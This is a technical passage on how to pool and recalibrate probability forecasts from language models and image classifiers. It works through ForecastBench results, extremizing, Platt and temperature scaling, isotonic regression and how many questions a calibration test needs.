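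*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that calibrated members do not necessarily produce a calibrated ensemble. It also shows that if the members and the ensemble are both calibrated, the ensemble can be no more accurate than its members are on average.

Averaging the predictions of calibrated networks produces an underconfident ensemble whenever it improves accuracy. A network's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any answer. The ensemble's confidence can't exceed the mean of its members' confidences, and it is lower whenever the members rank different answers first. Suppose several calibrated networks each classify about 80% of images correctly, with an average confidence of 80%. The ensemble's average confidence is then at most 80%, so if averaging raises accuracy to 84%, the ensemble is underconfident by at least 4 points.

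The effect of averaging depends on how much the networks differ. Networks trained on the same data often make nearly the same predictions, so averaging them changes little. An average of networks as similar as the five classifiers in Wang's 2026 experiments would keep almost all of its members' overconfidence, and if the members were calibrated instead, the average's underconfidence would be hard to detect.

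## Tests with pooled language models

The few direct tests of pooled language models have had mixed results. In one, the average forecast of fifteen models scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, probably because it was badly overconfident. In another, the average forecast from ten runs of a system that searches the news was too cautious. Most of the miscalibration in both tests seems to have been in the individual forecasts before pooling.

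In an early test in 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of twelve models on 31 yes/no questions from a live forecasting tournament. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reports that they could not statistically distinguish the median's accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. The result was promising for pooled models, but 31 questions are far too few to check calibration. If ten of the forecasts were near 80%, chance alone would typically shift the share of those ten events that occurred by about 13 percentage points.

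### Repeated runs of one system

The system described in *AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, runs a language model ten times per question, with a separate news search each time, and averages the ten forecasts. One test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that grades forecasts of future events as the answers become known. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the averaged forecasts scored 0.1140.

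Simple arithmetic explains why most of the gain from averaging comes from the first five runs. Suppose that a model's runs on one question scatter at random around a mean forecast m, with variance σ². If the outcome is y, the average of k runs has an expected Brier score of

(m − y)² + σ²/k

More runs reduce only the second term. Five runs remove 80% of it, ten remove 90% and twenty remove 95%. The two scores above imply that σ² is about 0.0047 on average, so a typical run lies about 7 percentage points from the mean. In the table, the scores for one and ten runs are measured, and the others are calculated from the formula.

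| Number of runs averaged | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1182 |
| 5 | 0.1145 |
| 10 | 0.1140 |
| 20 | 0.1138 |
| Unlimited | 0.1135 |

These values are approximate, because another random choice of single runs scored 0.1199.

The formula also shows why twenty samples from one model shouldn't be treated as twenty independent sources. All the runs share the same training and question, so anything the model misunderstands shifts m and every run with it. The runs differ because the model chooses its words partly at random and, in this system, because their searches find different articles. Averaging removes most of that noise but doesn't show how far m is from the right answer. If twenty runs all give 70%, the model's forecast is 70%. Treating the runs as independent and multiplying their odds from an even prior would give odds of about 23 million to 1.

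New evidence helped more than additional runs would have. A supervisor, which is another copy of the model, looks for disagreements between the ten runs and searches for facts that could settle them. Adding the supervisor lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1125, three times the improvement that the formula predicts from unlimited further runs. A supervisor that only read the ten forecasts and reasoned about them scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average.

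After pooling, the system moves its forecasts away from 50% by multiplying their log-odds by √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%. On the same 498 questions, this step lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging had given. The best factor for the system would have been 2.27.

The pool was too cautious on both sides of 50%. The correction helped most on forecasts between 60% and 80%, which it raised, and next most on those between 20% and 40%, which it lowered. So the factor above 1 was not due only to overly high forecasts of rare events, which were a possible explanation in the geopolitical tournament as well.

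Averaging cannot have caused much of this caution, so most of it must have been in the individual runs. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, runs that lie about 7 points from their mean have a correlation of about 0.95, and averaging ten of them raises the calibration slope by only 5%. *AIA Forecaster* suggests that post-training made the individual runs cautious, and describes runs that stopped at 95% on near-certain events because something unexpected might happen.

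The best factor for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters on the same questions was 1.72. People may need a similar correction for a different reason, since each has some evidence the others lack.

### Fifteen models without the news

Douven asked fifteen models without internet access for probabilities on questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, 44 of them to "yes". The table gives Brier scores for two groups of models, those that companies run on their own servers and smaller ones that Douven ran locally.

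| Pool | Average | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten company-hosted models | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.360 |
| Five small local models | 0.340 | 0.354 | 0.378 |

Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so all six pools did worse than someone with no opinion.

The average of all fifteen models scored 0.313. It also failed to distinguish events that happened from events that did not. In random pairs with one event of each kind, it gave the higher probability to the one that happened only 49.8% of the time. With so few questions, that figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the average may have had a little skill. If it had none, its calibration slope was zero and it should have forecast the base rate every time, but its score implies that its forecasts were typically 25 percentage points away from that rate.

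Some of those 25 points could come from a general lean towards "yes" or "no" rather than overconfidence, and Douven does not give a calibration curve that would separate the two. The comparison of pooling rules is still consistent with overconfidence. The logarithmic pool scored worse than the average in both groups, and it usually gives more extreme forecasts when most forecasters are on the same side of 50%.

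Douven also trained two methods to combine the forecasts, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on 160 earlier questions. On the 94 later ones, the regression scored 0.241 and the network 0.264. Both beat every individual model and every fixed rule, and Douven concludes that they exploit differences between the models' errors. However, the network scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and the regression scored only slightly better. Much of the improvement over the models and fixed rules probably came from moving forecasts back towards 50%.

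A formula that Douven extracted from the network supports this reading. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's, treats the difference as log-odds, and converts it into a probability. The difference is always between -1 and 1, so the formula can only give forecasts between 27% and 73%. If both models give 99%, the formula gives 50%. Even so, it scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, almost as well as the regression that used all fifteen models.

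We can't tell from the regression's weights whether it extremizes. Douven does not report their sum, and the regression applies them to probabilities instead of log-odds, so a sum of 1 would have no special meaning. Nine of the fifteen weights are negative, so a higher forecast from any of those nine models lowers the combined forecast. Shared errors can justify a negative weight, as they do for the weaker forecaster in the earlier example where two calibrated forecasters both say 70% and the right answer is 50%. But with fifteen weights and only 160 training questions, some of the negative weights are probably noise.

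Access to news may explain much of the difference between this pool and Bridgewater's. In August 2025, *AIA Forecaster* tested the system on open prediction markets, 64 of which closed soon afterwards. On those 64, it had a Brier score of 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, the latter also worse than always forecasting 50%. Models can give confident forecasts about events they know little about, and averaging does not supply the missing information. But search isn't always so important, as a version without it scored 0.1230 on the 498 older ForecastBench questions.

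### Pairs of models on ForecastBench

The largest of these tests, in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, uses ForecastBench to check whether two weaker models can together beat a stronger one. It covers 70 forecasters, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information. They form 16 overlapping groups, and all the members of a group forecast the same 1,000-plus yes/no questions. The test excludes the forecaster with the best Brier score in each group and pools the others in pairs, for a total of 1,121 pairs.

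Half of each group's questions are used to fit weights and the other half for testing. The table shows how often a pair's combined forecast was at least as good as both members' individual forecasts, first on the Brier score and then on expected calibration error (ECE).

| Rule | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66% | 42% |
| Logarithmic pool | 61% | 42% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by a factor of 1.12 | 54% | 37% |
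| Log-odds with fitted weights | 91% | 51% |
| Probabilities with fitted weights | 96% | 63% |

Plain averaging was more accurate than both members in about two thirds of pairs, but better calibrated than both in well under half. ECE measures the size of calibration errors but not their direction, so these figures don't show whether the averages were too cautious or too confident. The third row is more informative because it shows the effect of extremizing the averages by a factor of 1.12. This only moves a pooled forecast of 70% to 72%, but fewer pairs then beat both of their members. A general rule to extremize pooled language models would therefore have done harm here, although many of the pairs share a member and so aren't independent tests.

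### What the fitted weights show

The weights in an ordinary logarithmic pool sum to 1, but the fitted pool in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* allows any sum. A sum above 1 extremizes the pooled forecast, and a sum below 1 pulls it towards 50%. Giving two forecasts a weight of 1 each would be the same as multiplying their odds, assuming an even prior.

The paper lists the weights for the best pair in each group but does not report their sums. Adding the weights gives the figures below. The second row comes from a stricter selection of groups, and the last two rows come from separate groups for each subject.

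| Questions | Sum of the two weights | Groups with a sum above 1 | Two forecasts of 70% become |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, at least 1,000 shared questions | 0.76 to 1.58 | 9 of 16 | 66% to 79% |
| All subjects, at least 4,000 shared questions | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0 of 9 | 63% to 67% |
| Politics | 0.91 to 1.21 | 10 of 12 | 68% to 74% |
| Finance | 0.29 to 1.20 | 2 of 9 | 56% to 73% |

In the 16 main groups, the fitted weights sum to almost exactly 1 on average, so the best pairs overall needed neither extremizing nor damping. The groups with the most shared questions all needed damping, as did most of the finance groups, while most politics groups needed slight extremizing. Multiplying the odds, which is equivalent to weights that sum to 2, would turn two forecasts of 70% into 84%. None of these 46 pools reached a sum of 2, so by the fitted weights, multiplying the odds would have been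 overconfident for every pair.

The highest sum, 1.58, belongs to two closely related Meta models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The reason is more likely that each model was too cautious on its own than that the two had separate evidence. If separate evidence were the reason for extremizing, we would expect models from different developers to have the highest sums.

The sums can reflect more than overconfidence, because the fitted pool can only move forecasts towards or away from 50%. If a pair's forecasts are generally too high, damping can improve the score by lowering those above 50%, even when their spread is right. The models' forecasts probably were too high in general. ForecastBench includes combination questions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in the first but not the second. Only one of the four combinations of two events comes true, so a benchmark that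 asks about all four has a base rate of 25% on these questions.

The pool that applies weights directly to probabilities handles this lean better, because weights that sum to less than 1 lower every forecast. In the 16 main groups, its best pairs of weights sum to between 0.66 and 1.06, and 12 of the 16 sums are below 1. With a sum of 0.66, two forecasts of 70% become 47%, two of 20% become 13%, and the pool can never go above 66%.

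Such a success may involve little pooling. In one of the finance groups, the fitted weights were 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for its partner. The combined forecast was therefore Claude's probability cut by nearly half, yet it scored 0.201, better than the strongest single forecaster's 0.247. The best log-odds pair scored 0.246, hardly better than always forecasting 50%.

The paper therefore includes a control that adjusts each weaker forecaster separately. It fits a slope and a constant to the forecaster's log-odds on the training half, which can correct both overconfidence and a general lean toward one answer. The best adjusted forecaster matched or beat the strongest original forecaster in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched or beat the best pair in only 2.

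This is fair evidence that the second model usually adds something that recalibration can't. The comparison favours the pairs somewhat, because the paper picks the winners by their test scores. In the largest group it chooses the best of 136 pairs but of only 17 adjusted forecasters, so the pairs have more chances to win by luck. The adjusted forecasters are also trained to minimize log loss, while the pairs are trained to minimize the Brier score, which the paper uses to judge both.

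Larger pools brought little improvement. With fitted weights on the probabilities, the best pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups. The best pool of three did so in 12, and the best pools of four and five each did so in 11. The largest group has 6,188 possible pools of five, so the best of them should have looked better by luck alone. The lack of improvement suggests that the fourth and fifth models add very little.

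### Errors that models share

Disagreement between models is a poor guide to how much separate evidence they have. By Krüger's result, the average forecast's Brier score is lower than the mean of the individual scores by exactly the mean squared distance between the individual forecasts and the average. On the first 208 questions that Douven collected, the individual scores had a mean of 0.342 and the average forecast scored 0.266. The difference implies that a typical model was 28 percentage points from the average, four times as far as a typical run of Bridgewater's system. But the average forecast was still no better than a constant 50%, which would score 0.25, so much of that disagreement must have been noise.

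*Two Heads Are Better Than One* summarizes two other studies from 2026 that measured correlations between forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues found that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated, and that a somewhat weaker but different model can contribute more to a pool than another strong one. Jeddi and colleagues found that the more accurate a language model's forecasts are, the more they correlate with the combined forecasts of people.

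These findings are a good reason not to treat several leading models as independent sources, but they are about correlations between forecasts rather than between errors. The pattern Jeddi and colleagues found could appear even if the errors people made were entirely independent of the errors models made.

Douven comes closer to measuring shared errors by correlating the models' squared errors on the 94 later questions. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to have larger weights in the regression, whether positive or negative (a rank correlation of 0.48). A model's own accuracy had almost no relation to its weight. With only fifteen models, the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance. Squared errors also rise and fall together when some questions are harder than others, so their correlation doesn't directly measure shared evidence.

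Some of the information models share comes from the design of the test. ForecastBench's developers pooled nine forecasts per question, from three models with three prompts each. These are closer to three sources than nine, and fewer if the models learned from much the same text. Tests also often include the current price from a prediction market in the prompt. In *AIA Forecaster*, this improved the score of a model without search from 0.116 to 0.103 on a set of 76 market questions, although the price alone did better, at 0.096. If several models receive the same price, multiplying their odds counts it several times.

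Combining a model with a different kind of source can help more. On 1,610 harder forecasts, Bridgewater's system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A weighted average that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106. The system was less accurate than the market, but including it improved on the price alone, evidently because it added information or at least made different errors.

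### Leaked answers and linked questions

A model can only forecast an event if it has not already learned the outcome. Douven found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of questions that resolved before its training data ended and on 44% of later ones. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 78% and 51%. On the first 208 questions, the average forecast of the ten company-hosted models had a Brier score 26% lower than the average forecast of the five local models. On the 94 later questions, it was only 8% lower. Much of the apparent advantage of the larger, company-hosted models therefore probably came from having already learned the outcomes.

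Memorized answers also distort conclusions about pooling. If several models have partly memorized an outcome, their forecasts all shift toward it, and extremizing their average improves the score. The same extremizing can make forecasts of new events overconfident. Douven's regression and network were fitted to questions with this problem, so they may give some models too much weight.

Search can leak answers too, because a web page may have changed since the supposed date of the forecast. *AIA Forecaster* estimates that 1.65% of its search results revealed something from after that date. Replacing every seriously affected forecast with 50% only raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leaks do not explain the system's performance. Leaks did invalidate the test of an open model from OpenAI, which had the best score of any model tried. About 17% of its searches leaked information,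 affecting 57% of the questions. ForecastBench avoids most of this problem when it collects forecasts before the events, as it did for those in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*.

Even the large question sets contain less evidence than their size suggests. The 1,610 harder forecasts cover only 322 events, each at five different dates. If a forecaster's errors on the same event have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,610 forecasts provide about as much evidence as 380 independent ones. Outcomes of separate events can also be correlated. If 100 questions ask whether different shares will rise by the same day, and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information about average calibration as nine independent questions, because one bad day in the market can decide most of the outcomes.

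Linked questions are a particular concern for the fitted weights. In its main test, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* divides the parts of combination questions at random between the training half and the test half. One half may therefore contain "Will it rain in both cities?" and the other "Will it rain in the first city but not the second?", even though a "yes" to the first means a "no" to the second. The paper calculates its margins of error as though the parts were independent, so they are probably too narrow. For politics and finance, it keeps all the parts of a question in the same half, but shares that rise and fall together could still be in different halves.

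## How to calibrate a combined forecast and check it

Pooled forecasts from people have mostly been too cautious, while those from language models have been too cautious in some cases and overconfident in others. Anyone with a record of past pooled forecasts and their outcomes can estimate this error and correct new forecasts for it, which is called recalibration. The correction can be a single number, but estimating it well usually takes hundreds of resolved questions.

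### One number for the log-odds

Machine-learning researchers usually correct a classifier by temperature scaling, which raises every probability to a power β and rescales the results to sum to 1 (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). The temperature is 1/β. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 47%, 33% and 19%. A temperature below 1 moves them further apart.

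For a yes/no event, temperature scaling turns a forecast p into

p^β/(p^β + (1 − p)^β)

Baron and colleagues used this formula to extremize averaged forecasts. Both methods multiply the log-odds by β. Researchers usually choose a β below 1 to correct overconfident classifiers and one above 1 to correct overly cautious averages.

Suppose a pooled forecast is 70%, which is 0.85 in log-odds, and the base rate is 50%. If past outcomes give a slope of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, the corrected log-odds are 1.27, or 78%. With a slope of 0.7, they are 0.59, or 64%.

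If the base rate is b instead of 50%, one should stretch or shrink the distance from b:

corrected log-odds = log-odds of b + β × (log-odds of p − log-odds of b)

| Base rate | 70% becomes, with a slope of 1.5 | 70% becomes, with a slope of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 58% |
| 50% | 78% | 64% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 64% | 73% |

In the last row the pool has found evidence against the event, so extremizing lowers the forecast.

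Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for another kind of classifier, adds an intercept a: corrected log-odds = a + β × log-odds of p. The base-rate formula is the special case where a = (1 − β) × log-odds of b. A fitted intercept can also correct a general lean towards "yes" or "no", which a slope alone can't.

Some versions, including the one Dai and colleagues use, apply the line to the probability instead of its log-odds. No choice of slope and intercept then leaves a calibrated forecast unchanged. That may be why their version slightly raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Future-as-a-label-32B, a model that was already fairly well calibrated, from 0.046 to 0.061.

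### Fitting the slope

The usual way to choose β is to minimize the cross-entropy on resolved questions that weren't used to build the forecasts. Mattei and Loureiro show that this loss is convex in β, which makes the minimum easy to find. At the minimum, the average loss equals the average loss expected under the corrected forecasts. Fitting β this way therefore removes overconfidence in the first of Neyman's two senses, where forecasters expect a better score than they get.

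For forecaster C in the rain table, the best β is the calibration slope, 0.47. Applying it changes C's forecasts of 95% and 5% to 80% and 20%. The expected log loss rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and the actual log loss falls from 0.64 to 0.50.

The fit fails if every forecast in the sample was on the right side of 50%. The loss then keeps falling as β grows, so the fitted correction would push every forecast to 0% or 100%. This happens easily in small samples, such as about a third of the time with five independent questions that each have an 80% chance of going the expected way. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies, penalizing extreme values of β or capping β at 1. The cap makes sense for an overconfident classifier, but it would rule out any correction of an underconfident pool.

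Using another system's slope avoids the problem of fitting one but assumes that the two pools have the same error. The factor of √3 that helped Bridgewater's system came from theory. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same factor to another set of averaged language-model forecasts, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

It also made the forecasts less coherent. The forecasts for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but the squared error in that sum grew by 61%. For example, if a pool gives an event 60% and its negation 50%, the total is 110%. Multiplying both log-odds by √3 gives 67% and 50%, so the excess grows from 10 percentage points to 17.

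Even a fitted slope may not transfer well. In *AIA Forecaster*, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score on the 498 questions from 0.1140 to 0.1071 when it was fitted on the same benchmark, leaving out one question at a time. It lowered the score only to 0.1104, about half the improvement, when it was fitted on a different benchmark.

### More flexible curves

A straight line in log-odds can't correct a pool that is overconfident at one end of the scale and cautious at the other. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that the correction should never reverse the order of two forecasts. Suppose a pool has made 40 forecasts, ten at each of four values.

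| Forecast | Events that happened | Frequency | Isotonic correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 of 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 6 of 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 4 of 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% |

The frequencies in the middle two rows are in the wrong order, so the method merges those rows and gives both the combined frequency, 10 of 20. Merging neighbours until no pair is out of order gives the non-decreasing curve with the lowest squared error.

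This flexibility also makes isotonic regression sensitive to noise. If none of the ten events at 30% had happened, it would have corrected 30% to 0%, and the log loss would become infinite if a later event forecast at 30% happened. In *AIA Forecaster*'s comparison, isotonic regression scored 0.1097 when fitted on the same benchmark and 0.1134 when fitted on the other, worse than Platt scaling both times. The difference can disappear with more data. On 4,974 questions, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.0756 for isotonic regression and 0.0757 for Platt scaling.

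Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a curve between these two, the beta-transformed linear pool. It passes a weighted average of the forecasts through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β (a different β from the slope above). One fits the weights, α and β together by minimizing the log loss. If α = β = 1, the function leaves the average unchanged, so the result is the ordinary linear pool.

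If both parameters of the beta curve are 2, an average of x becomes 3x² − 2x³, so 70% becomes 78%. A log-odds slope of 1.5 gives almost the same results except near 0% and 100%. For example, the beta curve turns 99% into 99.97%, while the slope turns it into 99.90%. Equal parameters leave 50% unchanged, and unequal parameters move that fixed point. With α = 2 and β = 3 it is about 23%, so 30% rises to 35% and 10% falls to 5%, which would suit a pool of cautious forecasts about fairly rare events.

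### What temperature scaling guarantees

Temperature scaling has been popular for years, but Mattei and Loureiro found little theory about it, and they collect three guarantees. Raising the temperature makes a forecast less certain by almost any reasonable measure, including entropy. The scaled forecast is closer to the original, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, than any other forecast with the same entropy. And temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the log-probabilities that never changes which outcome is most likely.

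These guarantees matter less for pooled yes/no forecasts. Only two forecasts of a yes/no event have any given entropy, such as 70% and 30%, so being the closest one means little. Keeping the same outcome most likely can even be a drawback. With a base rate of 30% and a slope of 1.5, a forecast of 45% should become 53%, but temperature scaling alone can't move it across 50%.

None of the three guarantees calibration. With unlimited data, the fitted temperature is the best temperature available, but Mattei and Loureiro cite work showing that the best correction is often not linear, even in simple cases.

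The guarantee about uncertainty also fails for whole texts when the temperature applies to each token separately, as it ordinarily does in language models. In Mattei and Loureiro's example, a model writes two tokens, each with two options. The more likely first token, at 51%, leads to a near coin flip for the second token, while the other leads to a second token that is 99% certain. Lowering the temperature makes the 51% token more common, so the model reaches the near coin flip more often. The entropy of the pair rises from 1.05 nats at a temperature of 0.5 to 1.08 at 0.1. The effect is small here, but it means users can't count on a lower temperature to make whole texts more predictable.

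### Pool first, then calibrate

Since an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious, calibrating each member before averaging creates a new error. Correcting the average afterwards avoids this.

Suppose two forecasters each give a 95% or 5% chance of rain when their own evidence warrants 80% or 20%, and their evidence is independent given the outcome. Correcting each one gives the calibrated pair from the earlier example. When both predict rain, their average is 80%, although it rains on 94% of those days. If their raw reports are averaged instead, the average is 95%, 50% or 5%, and the correct probabilities are 94%, 50% and 6%. A slope of 0.94 corrects it exactly. The forecasters' overconfidence nearly offsets the underconfidence that averaging introduces, so correcting each forecaster first leaves the average underconfident.

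Rahaman and Thiery found the same with image classifiers. They trained networks to sort small photographs into 100 categories and compared the two orders. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 |
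| Average of temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Average, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 |

Calibrating the networks before averaging them gave the worst ECE in the table, even though each network was then well calibrated. Averaging the overconfident networks as they were did better on both measures, and calibrating that average did better still.

In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for an average was below 1, so their temperature scaling was extremizing. They also fitted one shared temperature to the networks to minimize the loss of the average rather than of each network. This left the networks slightly overconfident and worked about as well as correcting the average.

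If one member is far too confident and another is underconfident, the first dominates every average, and no slope applied after pooling can undo that. It then makes sense to correct each member, pool the corrected forecasts, and correct the pool. For a logarithmic pool, a logistic regression of the outcome on all the members' log-odds does all three steps at once, but it needs more data because it has a coefficient for each member.

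### How many questions a test needs

The most direct test of the result is to estimate the calibration slope on new questions, using the log-odds scale. It should be 1, with an intercept of 0. Mattei and Loureiro trace this test to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958. The slope comes with a standard error, which for forecasts spread evenly around 50% is roughly

1/√(n × average of p(1 − p)x²)

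where n is the number of independent questions, x is the log-odds of a forecast and p is the true chance of the event. The table applies this formula to a pool whose true slope is 0.8. The last column gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance that a test at the usual 5% level will distinguish that slope from 1.

| Forecasts | Standard error with 100 questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
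| All 40% or 60% | 0.50 | 4,900 |
| All 30% or 70% | 0.25 | 1,200 |
| All 20% or 80% | 0.17 | 550 |
| All 10% or 90% | 0.13 | 320 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.18 | 670 |

Detecting a slope of 0.8 takes between 300 and 700 resolved questions if the pool's forecasts are well spread out, and thousands if they stay close to 50%. With 100 questions and an even spread, an estimated slope of 0.8 is compatible with a true slope anywhere from about 0.45 to 1.15. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the slope's distance from 1, so a slope of 0.6 takes about a quarter as many, or slightly fewer.

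### Boldness-recalibration

A calibration test may find no error only because it has too little data, so a forecaster could make the forecasts sharper and still pass. Guthrie and Franck (2024) give a method for doing this in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*. They fit a slope and intercept, as in Platt scaling, and calculate the probability, given the outcomes, that the forecasts need no correction. The user sets a minimum for that probability, such as 95%, and the method finds the slope and intercept that spread the forecasts out as far as possible without going below it.

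The example is FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for the 868 games of the 2020–21 National Hockey League season, which gave the home team a 26% to 78% chance of winning. The best-fitting slope was 1.40, which suggests the forecasts were too cautious, yet the method gave them a 99% probability of being calibrated. The 95% version used a slope of 1.96, which widened the range to 10–91%.

For comparison, Guthrie and Franck made a second set of forecasts from random numbers. The method rated these as almost certainly miscalibrated. Its best fit moved them to between 51% and 56%, close to the 53% of games that home teams won, and even the 95% version kept them between 43% and 64%. Boldness-recalibration therefore does not make forecasts bold when they contain no information.

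The probability of calibration is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Guthrie and Franck give "calibrated" and "not calibrated" equal chances beforehand and use a standard approximation, which leads to

probability of calibration = 1/(1 + e^s/n)

where s is the total log loss, in nats, that the best slope and intercept would save over n questions. If they save nothing, 868 games give 99.9%. The reported 99% implies a saving of about 2.1 nats. By a conventional test of slope and intercept together, a saving that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The slope alone was about two standard errors above 1, so these forecasts offer mild evidence of caution and hardly 99% confidence in calibration.

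By the same formula, the 95% version can lose as much as 3.8 nats. A conventional test would reject such forecasts at the 5% level. They are also overconfident by the best available estimate. The slope that best fits the outcomes is 1.40, but the method used 1.96, which leaves a calibration slope of 0.71. The best fit turns a 70% forecast into 76%, while the 95% version turns it into 82%. Guthrie and Franck intend the method for people who would knowingly trade some calibration for sharper forecasts. Someone who wants a calibrated pool should use the best fit.

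### Diagrams and calibration error

A slope near 1 can hide errors that cancel out, so it helps to draw a reliability diagram. The forecasts are sorted into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and the diagram plots how often the events in each bin happened against the bin's average forecast. If the pool is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. If it is too cautious, they lie below the diagonal at low forecasts and above it at high ones. Each point is uncertain. With 64 independent questions in a bin near 80%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

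The ECE is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) notes that the choice of bins can affect the result. Forecaster C is an extreme case. C's ECE is 0.15 with two bins but zero with one bin for the whole scale, because C's average forecast equals the base rate.

Small samples push the ECE up. Chance moves each point off the diagonal, and these errors don't cancel because the ECE averages their absolute sizes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100% has an expected ECE of about 0.31 × √(bins/questions).

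| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

An ECE of 0.10 is therefore poor on 10,000 questions but unremarkable on 100. Comparing the ECEs of forecasters is also risky when their forecasts fill different numbers of bins. After the best correction, FiveThirtyEight's hockey forecasts had an ECE of 0.038 and the random numbers had 0.021. The correction had squeezed the random numbers into a narrow range that filled few bins, so noise added less to their ECE.

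### Scores on held-out questions

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, as the random numbers show, so the last check is whether the correction improves a proper score on questions not used to fit it. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* fits Platt scaling on four fifths of its data, applies it to the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every case has been held out once.

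Improvements in the score are small compared with the random variation in individual outcomes. Suppose the pool always says 70% and the correct probability is 78%. Correcting the forecast to 78% lowers the expected Brier score by about 0.0065. Detecting that improvement reliably takes about 800 independent questions, even when the two scores are compared on each question.

The choice of score matters too. *AIA Forecaster* and most other tests of language models use the Brier score, which penalizes overconfidence near 0 and 1 only slightly. Suppose events forecast at 95% happen 95% of the time. Extremizing these forecasts by √3, to 99.4%, raises the expected Brier score by 4% and the expected log loss by 32%.

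In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events, once by Brier score and once by log loss. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. One person came third by Brier score and last by log loss because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. With so few questions, chance explains part of the disagreement, but anyone testing an extremized pool should look at both scores.

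### Linked questions and changing conditions

All these sample sizes assume independent questions. If each event has five forecasts with an error correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example from Bridgewater's harder test, the sample size of 670 in the slope table rises to about 2,800 forecasts, covering about 560 events.

Linked forecasts can also make a held-out test too easy. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests its Platt scaling by leaving out one forecast at a time, and notes that the results may be optimistic because forecasts of the same question at other dates stay in the training data. The remedy is to hold out whole events, or whole periods if one shock could decide many events, and to calculate margins of error by resampling those groups instead of single forecasts.

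Conditions also change, so *When Do Language Models Add Value?* refits its corrections over time, using only outcomes already known at each date. It fits one correction to all questions and another to each type of question, then averages the two, giving the type's correction a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions of that type. With 50 such questions, an overall slope of 1.1 and a type slope of 1.5 would average to 1.3. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses a similar compromise for ForecastBench, fitting one slope for all nine sources of questions and a separate intercept for each source, with a penalty that keeps the intercepts small.

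Dai and colleagues fitted both kinds of correction to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then tested them on later questions from those sites and on questions from Kalshi.

| Model and test questions | Uncorrected ECE | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, same sites | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, same sites | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.054 |
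| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.152 |

Both corrections helped on the sites they came from but hurt on Kalshi. On the original sites, recalibration reduced expected calibration error (ECE) more than pooling did. Averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B lowered its ECE only to 0.097.

A difference in base rates is a likely reason the correction failed on Kalshi. The corrected models were right on about 82% of the Metaculus and Polymarket questions even though they were weak at telling events that happened from events that didn't, which suggests that most of those questions resolved to "no". On Kalshi they were right on about 60%. If fewer Kalshi questions resolved to "no", a correction that had learned to lower most forecasts would have lowered them too far.

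If only the base rate has changed, one can keep the slope and change the intercept by the log-odds of the new base rate minus the log-odds of the old one. A move from 20% to 40% adds 0.98, which turns a corrected forecast of 20% into 40% and one of 50% into 73%.

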